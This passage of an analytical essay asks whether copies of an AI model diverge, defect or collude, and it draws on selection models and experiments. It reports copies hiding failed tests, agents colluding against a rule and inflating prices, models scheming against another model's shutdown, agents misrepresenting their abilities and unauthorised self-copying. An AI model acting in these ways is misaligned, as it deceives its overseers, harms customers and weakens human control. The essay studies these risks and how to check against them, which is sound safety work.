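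The faulty reports might affect the new copies even though they would be a small part of the data. The German lists made up less than 5% of the largest mixture that Clarke and colleagues used, and they had more effect there than on their own. In most of these experiments, though, the teacher wrote all the data, so a small share might have less effect. If the faulty reports all mentioned the same client, the new copies might show the fault only when they worked for that client.

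### When a difference becomes a conflict

None of these experiments made diverged copies compete for anything, so none demonstrates a conflict of interest between copies. Whether a difference leads to conflict depends partly on what the copies share. Suppose one coding copy has a note to put speed first, and another has a note to test everything thoroughly. On separate servers, they would just work differently. On a shared test server, every extra test the careful copy runs would delay the fast one, so neither could follow its note fully without hindering the other.

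Copies can also conflict without diverging at all, as when two of them follow the same self-referring goal. If fine-tuning gave all thousand copies the same tendency to hide failed tests, this serious fault would not make them disagree, and a copy checking another's work might see nothing wrong.

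## Could selection favour copies that defect?

Selection could favour defecting copies if they can pass on whatever makes them defect, and if defecting leads people or software to copy them more often. An ordinary conversation passes nothing on, but notes, prompts and fine-tuned versions can pass on a tendency to defect. Which of them spread depends mainly on who does the copying and what they measure.

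### Variation, inheritance and unequal copying

In cancer, mutant cells differ from their neighbours, pass the difference on and leave more descendants. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) takes these three conditions for selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin and points out that none depends on DNA.

Selection can only favour a habit that is passed on to later copies, and a habit picked up in one conversation is normally lost when the conversation ends. Suppose an angry customer leads a customer-support copy to refuse every refund. That copy now differs from the others, but its habit exists only in its context. The next copy starts from the company's original instructions, so it doesn't inherit the habit. The habit can be passed on if the operator forks the copy, gives its transcript to another agent or trains the model on that transcript.

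Notes and prompts can meet all three conditions. Suppose a coding copy writes in a shared memory, "Run all your tests early, before the queue fills up." Other copies read the note, and some write their own versions. If the company tells its agents to follow the notes of whichever agent finished the most tasks, this note may spread while notes that advise leaving room for others disappear. The text itself reproduces, and it can reach all thousand copies without anyone changing the weights or starting a new copy.

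Fine-tuned versions can meet the conditions too. Suppose a vendor sells several versions of a coding agent and bases next year's on whichever sells best. A version that floods shared servers finishes its own customer's work sooner but delays other customers' work. A customer who sees only the faster results will probably keep it. Hendrycks adds that traits can also pass to models that aren't duplicates of earlier ones, when a developer imitates a successful rival or reuses old training data.

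Rana and Singh (2026) propose in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that risk assessments look for these components of evolution in the whole agent system, as well as testing the model.

### How fast a defector could spread

Suppose a company runs a million copies in rounds. After each round, it launches new copies from the old ones in proportion to their scores, carrying over their notes and keeping the total at a million. Each copy earns 18 points from its own work and plays one Prisoner's Dilemma with another copy over the test server. One copy has a note telling it to defect by flooding the queue. Its partner cooperates, so it scores 18 + 3 = 21, while almost all the others score 18 + 2 = 20, giving it a 5% advantage. The advantage stays close to 5% as the note spreads, because defecting earns one extra point whatever the partner does.

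Each round multiplies the ratio of defectors to cooperators by 1.05. The ratio starts at 1 to 999,999, and defectors make up half of the population when it reaches 1 to 1:

1.05ⁿ = 999,999, so n = ln(999,999) / ln(1.05) ≈ 283

Defectors take 189 of these 283 rounds to reach 1%, so an operator who checked a small sample of copies might see nothing wrong for most of that time. Once every copy defects, each scores 19 instead of 20.

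Now suppose the company restores all the copies to the original every 50 rounds, and the note reappears in one copy each time. The defectors multiply by 1.05⁵⁰, or about 11.5, so they reach only about 11 in a million before each restart. Restarts work less well against a variant with a larger advantage:

| Advantage per round | Rounds to reach half of all copies | Share after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
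| 1% | 1,388 | Under 2 in a million |
| 5% | 283 | 11 in a million |
| 20% | 76 | 0.9% |
| 50% | 34 | 99.8% |

If copies earned only their points from the server, the defector would start with a 50% advantage, with 3 points against 2.

The most important assumptions are that the variant gains by harming the group and that nobody removes it. A note on a faster way to run tests could spread at the same rate and benefit everyone. If the company found and deleted the flooding note from one in twenty defectors each round, the defectors' advantage would disappear.

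Luck also matters. If defectors leave 1.05 copies on average, some would leave two and others none. If the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, a single defector has only about a 9% chance of founding a lineage that lasts.

A restart also has to remove whatever the variant passes on, including notes in shared memory, and it has to begin from the clean original. If the company used its highest-scoring copy as the template instead, that copy would be a defector in this example, and a single restart would give the note to all million copies. A body that grows from one selfish cell leaves few offspring. A company full of defectors also does worse, but this selects against the note only if someone compares the company with a better one.

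### Strategies handed down between generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an early experiment in which agents with the same weights passed strategies to later generations. Each population had 12 agents, all running on the same model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o). Each agent started with 10 units, and the agents met in pairs for 12 rounds. One agent in each pair could give any share of its units to its partner, who received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, but donors could see how much their partner had given in the previous round, and some of what earlier partners had given. The richest six agents went on to the next generation, where six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. This continued for ten generations.

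The richest agents survived, but selection did not always favour those that gave least. Over the generations, average wealth rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell with GPT-4o. In each model's best run, selection favoured more generous agents in six generations with Claude and in only two with GPT-4o. Claude's later strategies protected givers by penalising misers. One started by giving 62% and cut its donations to partners who had recently given less than 24%.

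Cooperation also depended on how a population began. It failed to develop in two of Claude's five runs, where the first generation gave 44% and 47% on average. In the three successful runs, the first generation gave between 50% and 54%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population starting below some threshold is bound to end in mutual defection, though five runs are too few to locate that threshold.

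More recent experiments give mixed results on how selection affects cooperation. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that models' bias towards cooperation survived selection in populations of 12 that played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three other social dilemmas and modelled users who copy the setups of other people's successful agents. This imitation tended to leave large groups badly off. This account of imitation leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, so real users might copy one another more slowly.

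Group size may explain part of the disagreement. In a pair, an agent can punish a defector by defecting in return, but in a fund shared by hundreds, an agent that stops contributing punishes everyone. The games also differed, so it is hard to tell how much size mattered.

Copies can also start with different aims. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), researchers divided a population of Kimi-K2 agents equally among cooperative, deceptive and plain payoff-maximising types. The agents wrote programs that could read each other's code, and a type became more common when it earned more than average. In a coin-collecting game, the plain payoff-maximisers took over from most starting mixtures, so instructions to deceive gave agents no lasting advantage in that game.

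Variation among members sometimes helps a group. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) simulated simple rule-based agents that fished a shared lake. When the fish recovered slowly, altruistic groups lasted longer, while selfish ones tended to overfish until the stock collapsed. Mixed groups typically did best when the fish recovered quickly, because selection could act on a wider range of behaviour.

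### A market that selected for bad answers

Changes caused by a model's own habits can look like the result of selection. In Vallinder and Hughes's best runs, new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were less generous. Those populations might have changed in the same direction even if the researchers had picked the survivors at random.

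*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye et al., 2026) added a control group to separate the two effects. The study ran 20 agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency. In each of 25 rounds, it attempted an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units for its answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents lost 500 units for each wrong answer, and in the other, they paid 1 unit for every token they wrote. To break even, an agent had to get 80% of its answers right in the first market, or average no more than 100 tokens per answer in the second.

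When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers chose one of the five most profitable survivors, had Claude rewrite its prompt with some variation and gave the result to a new agent. In the control group, they replaced two random agents each round with variations on other random agents. The table gives averages over ten runs:

| What cost the agents money | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
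|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Nothing (control) | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, the surviving prompts contained lines such as "Do not write a single word". With little room to work through the sums, the agents usually got them wrong. In eight of the ten runs, all 20 final agents descended from one founder. Accuracy in the control group rose, though not by a statistically significant amount, so rewriting the prompts doesn't by itself explain the collapse in accuracy. Rewriting might explain the longer answers in the first market, since their length didn't differ significantly from the control group's.

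The agents did not know the payment rules, receive feedback or remember earlier rounds, so they could not have planned to cheat. They also did not interact, so the harm fell on the customer who paid for useless answers, not on another copy. But people designed this market and controlled every step of the copying, and it still favoured a trait nobody had asked for. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that most real AI systems charge for tokens or limit them.

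### Text that spreads by itself

A prompt can also spread without an experimenter choosing it. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez describes chatbot personas that seem to spread through their users. Some personas led users to create "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other conversations. Users also moved personas from ChatGPT to other models, often apparently at the chatbot's suggestion.

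*Persona Parasitology* separates what a persona intends from what helps its pattern spread. A persona may sincerely favour peaceful coexistence and still belong to a pattern that selection has made better at exploiting its hosts. Asking such a persona about its goals would reveal little about the harm it might do. These posts describe and interpret what people have seen in ordinary use, so it is uncertain how much the personas spread through selection and how much because users enjoy them.

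*Mind Viruses* (2026) studied self-propagating ideas in a more controlled setting. Each agent had a file describing its persona, a channel that might connect it to other agents, and an open-ended instruction to continue its task or find one. A second version of the instruction loosely imitated the messages that wake agents on Moltbook, the social platform for AI agents. Agents in such conditions can pass text to one another without a person approving it, so an idea could spread because it leads agents to repeat it, even if it makes them worse at their work.

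### Will selection make AIs selfish?

Hendrycks argues that competition will tend to produce selfish AIs, even if many developers try to build altruistic ones. Suppose one company instructs its agents never to break the law, while a rival tells its agents only to avoid getting caught. The rival's agents have all the same options plus illegal ones, so they will do better whenever an undetected offence is profitable. Other companies must copy the rival or lose business. Similarly, an agent that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off. Hendrycks counts behaviour as selfish if it spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, so none of this requires bad intentions. A generation of AIs might last only minutes, so such traits could build up faster than people can respond.

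Hendrycks mainly worries that AIs will be selfish towards people. He expects kin selection to make AIs favour one another, because they are far more similar to each other than to humans. But that similarity is a weak reason for copies to trust each other. Weights that nearly all the competing agents share add nothing to relatedness, and the copy with the flooding note, like a mutant cell, is unrelated to its neighbours at the one point where they differ. Hendrycks also warns that selection could leave AIs in constant conflict with one another, which seems closer to what the theory predicts here.

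Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AIs can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the same conditions but has produced many meek and obedient breeds, because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Breeders who wanted fighting dogs produced those instead. Selection reliably produces selfishness only when no intelligent agent chooses who reproduces. Developers choose which models to release, change and retire, so Boudry and Friederich regard today's AIs as domesticated.

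Boudry and Friederich also think AI development differs from typical Darwinian evolution because engineers can redesign a whole system instead of waiting for small mutations, and they borrow ideas from rivals, so one system can inherit from several lineages. Competition also doesn't always make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete for passengers, but flying has become much safer, partly because of regulation and partly because a bad safety record drives customers away. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral" by copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources such as computing time.

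The airline example depends on passengers knowing about crashes and wanting to avoid them. A customer whose agent floods a shared server sees only that the work finished early. If customers choose agents by speed, they will favour the one that floods the server, even though people make every decision. Pilgrim's token market has the same weakness. Boudry and Friederich are probably right that selection alone doesn't produce selfishness, but human control protects the group only when the people in charge notice the harm and take it into account.

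Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that breeding AI for greater cognitive capacity may weaken people's control. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also worked without understanding genes. That is true, but misjudging a model could do more harm than misjudging a puppy, because a developer may release millions of copies of the model.

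### How copies differ from cancer cells

Whether the cancer comparison applies depends on four differences between cells and copies:

| | Cells in a body | Copies of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls copying | Each cell, through controls that a mutation can disable | Usually the developer or operator |
| Where changes come from | Mostly random mutations | Design, accident or the agents' own edits |
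| Whether anyone can check for changes | The cell's repair machinery misses some | An operator can check weights exactly, but not what a note will lead to |
| What a defector passes on | Its mutation, to its daughter cells | Nothing, unless someone reuses its notes, prompt or weights |

A copy usually can't start more copies of itself unless its operator has given it the tools. This barrier may be weakening. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting flaws in the computers they ran on. Operators can also give up control themselves, for instance by letting software relaunch whichever agents score best. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry counts automated searches for better prompts and models as domestication, because people choose the benchmarks. But choosing the benchmarks offers little protection if nobody checks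 how the winners got their scores.

Deliberate changes are not always safer than random ones. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents competed for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. The agents began misrepresenting their abilities, which won them more contracts. An agent that edits its instructions for a purpose may find a profitable deception much sooner than one that rewrites them at random.

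The clearest advantage copies have over cells is that they can be checked exactly. Boudry and Friederich put the error rate of DNA copying at about one letter in 100,000 before proofreading and repair, and at most one in ten billion afterwards. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint of a file of weights and compare it with the original's. Changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint, so an operator can confirm that every copy has the approved weights. But a matching fingerprint doesn't show that the approved weights are free of faults, and fingerprints are little help in checking notes, which have to change to be useful.

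Finally, selection can favour defection only if the defecting copy gains something it can pass on. A mutant cell that takes extra food can use it to divide, but a coding copy that floods the queue only gets its results sooner, and it passes nothing on when its session ends. Boudry similarly argues that a deployed model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its success doesn't affect whether it spreads.

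Selection can't favour defection in a conversation that leaves nothing behind, but it can if a developer trains the next model on the conversations that users liked best. Pilgrim and colleagues cite El and Zou, who found in 2025 that fine-tuning models to compete for an audience's approval also increased harmful behaviour. Notes that agents save can have a similar effect, since notes made cheating more common for Claude Opus 4.8 on a coding benchmark. If cheating raised agents' scores and a company shared its top scorers' notes with all the others, it would unintentionally select for cheating.

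## What keeps copies cooperating, and who benefits?

If drift and bad notes divide copies, an operator can frequently restart them from a clean original, or make sure they gain nothing by defecting, without changing their goals. Both methods have some success, but people don't always benefit when copies cooperate, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

### Shulman's superorganisms

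Shulman made the argument for restarts before today's language models existed, when writing about software emulations of human brains. An owner could save an emulation's state, start any number of copies from it, and test some of them exhaustively, with staged situations and direct inspection of the software, to learn where their loyalties lay. The other copies would begin with the same loyalties. Because experience might later change a copy's values, the owner would let each one work only briefly before deleting it and starting a fresh one from the saved state.

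Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group could be very productive because its owner could save a worker when it is most alert, copy it for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. The owner could also train thousands or millions of copies in different ways and keep only the best as a template for the next generation. But emulations that cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape.

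Some people might accept these terms. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of the philosophers who responded accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who takes the first view might see being replaced by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future copies would want them to care about one another, because it would value them all equally.

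Shulman expects competition to favor superorganisms. Cheap copying would push wages down to the cost of running an emulation, so a group with even a modest advantage could outbid others for computing power. A superorganism might also start a war in which it lost 90% of its members, since it could replace them afterwards. A government could staff its police with identical loyal copies, whether to protect a democratic constitution or to make a dictatorship permanent. Rival states could use the same method to enforce a treaty. Each would let in a joint team of inspectors, knowing that regular restarts would erase any secrets they learned.

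### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson replies that constant restarts would slow innovation. If one copy adapts to legal work and another to designing chips, there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into a single mind. An owner who allows only one template would have to pick the copy that does best on average, which may be worse at each job than a specialist.

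Hanson also thinks shared values achieve less than Shulman supposes. Agents with identical values can still coordinate badly, and the parts of a large system may develop different values as they adapt to local conditions. Finding and correcting these differences could take a lot of resources. In nature and in human organisations, strong loyalty is more common within a family or a firm than across a species or a nation.

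Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the same gains more cheaply. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its computer. Emulations would need property rights anyway to prevent theft by copies of other emulations, and applying those rights among copies of the same emulation would add little cost. Hanson accepts that copies of one highly trained worker could coordinate a bit more easily, but sees no reason to expect this to unite a whole civilisation.

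### What applies to language models

Shulman's saved state already exists for language models as a file of weights and a set of original instructions. An operator can test copies and start more from the same file. The operator's software can end a session without a copy's consent, so the copies don't have to be willing to sacrifice themselves. This helps the operator, because the unmodified models in Hao and Ho's study often didn't accept an identical replacement.

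Hanson's point about lost learning applies to a model's context and memory, but not to its weights, which ordinary work doesn't change. After a restart, a coding copy that had just worked out how a large program fits together may have to start again. Suppose relearning takes an hour, and each hour of a session carries a 1% chance of drift. If the copy restarts every four hours, it spends a quarter of its time relearning, and about 4% of sessions drift. If it restarts every 20 hours, it spends only 5% of its time relearning, but about 18% of sessions drift.

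Keeping the notes avoids much of this waste. Notes from several copies are also easier to combine than several minds, because people and software can read them as text. But notes can preserve a habit through a restart, as when agents turned one user's impatience into a lasting rule against asking for confirmation. An operator might keep notes about facts, such as where a program stores its settings, and delete notes about how to behave, though some notes will be hard to classify.

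Hanson's doubts about shared values seem well founded too. The copies of o3 that withheld information from one another had the same weights and the same stated goal. Restarting them would have produced more copies with the same tendency.

### Testing a restart

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether wiping agents' memories stops them from breaking a rule together. Two copies of a model each checked a piece of code and then decided whether to accept the other's work. The rule allowed them to accept it only after seeing a complete log, but the logs were too long to send, so they should always have refused. But they earned points for correctly judging whether the work was sound, and accepting it usually earned them points.

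Once a pair had accepted each other's work twice, Cahyono saved its history and continued from that point under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents then accepted:

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The agents learned that rewards had stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each improper acceptance cost 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
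| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stopped and both agents lost their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Wiping only one agent's memory was less effective than wiping both. With no rewards, the fresh agent always refused, but its partner still accepted between 56% and 99% of the time, depending on the model. When rewards continued, the fresh agent often learned to accept too. Collusion returned within five episodes in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of the 15 runs where both agents started fresh. An operator who suspects two copies of colluding should therefore restart both.

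Even restarting both agents may not stop collusion for long if the incentive remains. While the rewards continued, all 15 pairs of DeepSeek agents colluded again within five episodes of losing their memories. Removing the cause worked better. When Cahyono let the agents send complete logs and gave one of them faulty work, the other accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases, although both still had their memories. These agents had been bending a rule that made their job impossible, so the experiment may have little bearing on collusion for more selfish reasons.

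### Faults that survive a restart

Restarting copies from one saved state removes differences that have built up since the last restart, much as the single-cell bottleneck does in animals. Neither can remove a fault that was there at the start, so if the saved weights contain a tendency to hide failed tests, every new copy will have it.

Shulman's loyalty tests might catch such a fault before the operator makes more copies, but they could also miss it, especially if it appears only in certain contexts, like the misaligned answers that one fine-tuned GPT-4o gave to a user on a fishing trip.

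*When AI Agents Clash* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three Claude agents worked on the same software project with incompatible instructions. If an operator restarted such agents with the same instructions, they would still have the same reasons to clash.

### Making cooperation pay

Agents that have different goals, or care only about themselves, may still cooperate if the rules reward it. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several such rules in four games:

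- the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as the game between the two coding copies
- a public goods game, in which three players can contribute to a fund that grows by half
- a trust game, in which one player invests and the other decides whether to share the returns
- the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers each gain by setting a slightly lower price than the other

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. They told each to maximise its own points and tried every combination of players, including copies of the same model. In the results, 0% means the payoff when everyone defects and 100% the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switched to whichever models earned the most:

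| Rules | What players could do | Average payoff | After users switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Play a single round | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | Play the same partner again and see recent rounds | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation | Meet new partners and see their recent choices | 32% | Not measured |
| Fuller reputation | Also see how those partners' earlier partners had behaved | 23% | Not measured |
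| Mediator | Let a third party choose for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | Agree on payments that depend on what each player does | 80% | 100% |

Without special rules, the simulated switching eliminated the more cooperative models, much as the note about flooding the queue spread among a million copies. But switching made cooperation almost universal when the rules included repetition, mediators or contracts. Selection can therefore favour cooperation among selfish agents if the rules make defecting a poor strategy.

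### Why contracts and mediators need no kinship

Suppose the two coding copies sign a contract under which a copy that floods the queue pays its partner two points. A copy that floods while its partner holds back gets 3 − 2 = 1 point, and the partner gets 0 + 2 = 2. If both flood, their payments cancel out and each gets 1. A copy therefore gets 2 points for holding back and 1 for flooding, whatever its partner does. Any payment of more than one point would make holding back the better choice.

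A mediator can achieve something similar without payments. Suppose it announces that it will hold back on behalf of both copies if both delegate to it, but will flood the queue on behalf of a copy that delegates alone. Delegating then never leaves a copy worse off. If its partner delegates, a copy gets 2 points by delegating too and at most 1 by acting for itself. If its partner doesn't delegate, the mediator floods the queue, as a selfish copy would have done anyway.

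Neither calculation includes relatedness, similarity or concern for the partner, so both would work equally well if the two agents ran on rival companies' models. Repetition and reputation don't require kinship either. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these methods can in theory support full cooperation, but with repetition and reputation an agent has to judge what others will do later and whether they will reward good behaviour. Under the reputation rules, 58% of the models' explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players. The models also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history.

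Contracts and mediators largely settle whether players cooperate, and who benefits, before play begins. Each model proposed a contract or mediator, all the players voted, and at least one proposal usually won unanimous approval. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group, including models that would have designed a poor one. Mediators did slightly worse than contracts on average because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator.

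The gains were uneven. Under contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56% of the payoff from full cooperation, while the version of Gemini without reasoning averaged 114%. Tewolde and colleagues think Claude was sometimes too generous. A user whose agent signs a bad contract may do poorly even when the group does well.

Contracts also need enforcement, which the researchers' software provided automatically. The company with the shared server could enforce a contract by charging copies for extra tests, much as Hanson would use property rights. But the charge would only deter behaviour that the server can measure, so a copy would still gain if it could delay others in a way that didn't count as an extra test.

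### When people pay for the cooperation

Cooperation among agents can harm others. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on the model DeepSeek-R1 set prices for competing sellers over many rounds. Two agents told to value long-term profit settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level, which benefited the sellers but would have left their customers paying more.

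Differences between the agents protected customers to varying degrees:

| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that wanted quick profits | 10% |
| One agent with more data about past prices than the other | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

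Giving the agents different goals or information weakened collusion, but giving them models of different sizes hardly changed it. The smaller model tended to follow the larger one. So a regulator can't rely on sellers using different weights to prevent collusion, and should probably also look at the agents' goals and which data they share.

Adding agents made collusion harder in this setting, at least once there were more than three. In a different setting, *More than Independent* (2026) found that larger groups of copies colluded more, while groups that mixed two models colluded less. Whether having more agents protects people may depend on whether each extra agent makes coordination harder or just adds another participant.

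Agents may also protect one another from the people in charge. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that researchers at Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz found that leading models sometimes tried to prevent another model's shutdown, against their instructions. A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, found that models protected human colleagues about as much as AI ones, so this behavior does not seem to depend on shared weights. That is mildly reassuring for anyone worried about copies forming an alliance, but it also means that a checker running on a different model might be as lenient as a copy.

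### Copies that fail together

A checker can be perfectly honest and still miss an error because it has the same blind spots as the agent it checks. Suppose one copy overlooks 10% of security flaws and a second copy, which reviews its work, also overlooks 10%. If their errors were independent, both would miss only 1% of flaws. In general, with an error rate of p and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the share that both miss is:

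p² + ρp(1 − p)

*SynthAVE* (2026) measured these correlations among 21 AI judges that checked product data. They averaged 0.53 for pairs from the same model family and 0.34 for pairs from different families. At these correlations, two reviewers from the same family would both miss about 5.8% of the flaws, and two from different families about 4.1%. Using a second family therefore helps, but it is far from an independent check. Errors would probably be at least as correlated between exact copies as between models from the same family.

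Adding more reviewers soon stops helping. The usual estimate of how many independent votes n judges are worth is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the 21 judges in *SynthAVE*, whose average correlation was 0.36, this gives about 2.6 votes. If the correlation were 0.53 throughout, even a thousand judges would count as fewer than two votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reached a similar result with a smaller panel. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

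*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges on different models were still worth only about two votes by this measure. The same judges were worth more, up to about 6.5 independent human labels, when measured by how varied their departures from human opinion were. Replacing one or two members of smaller panels with less similar models increased this variety by 25% to 56% and slightly improved accuracy. The replacements were often weaker judges than the models they replaced, so the best individual judges do not always form the best panel.

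Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same errors, as were models from the same developer or with the same architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model gave the right answer to 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to select it.

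Discussion among copies can strengthen the errors they share. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had one agent write code and four others review it over five rounds. All the agents ran on the same model, but each had a different role. The process cut security flaws by up to half overall. Yet some kinds of flaw became more common in code that the reviewers considered ready to use, because the reviewers grew more confident and more alike in their judgements. In a hiring task, the researchers made one agent biased for two rounds, and the bias spread to the others and persisted after they removed its source.

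Neither rerunning the teams with different random choices nor mixing models removed these problems. This is consistent with the lower correlations between families in *SynthAVE*, because a mixed team may make fewer shared errors than a team of copies and still make enough for the same weaknesses to appear.

Copies find it hard to give different answers even when they try. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models and a group of people tasks such as naming a city. When trying to give the same answer as a partner, copies of a model succeeded 72% of the time and people 31%. When trying to give a different answer, copies still matched 27% of the time and people 4%. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy had little effect.

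This can harm users when they need variety. In a worked example by Ballestero and colleagues, two employers use AI agents to screen applicants, half of whom are highly productive. If one agent reads CVs and the other reads application letters, 73% of the people hired are highly productive. If both read the same documents, only 69% are, because both employers make offers to the same wrongly favoured applicants.

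The company with a thousand copies could reduce this risk in refunds by giving each checker different evidence from the copy it checks. If the support copy reads the customer's messages, the checker could use the order and payment records without seeing the support copy's reasoning. Simple software could also reject any refund larger than the original payment. It would have no loyalty to the support copy and wouldn't share the model's blind spots, but it could catch only the errors someone had thought to specify.
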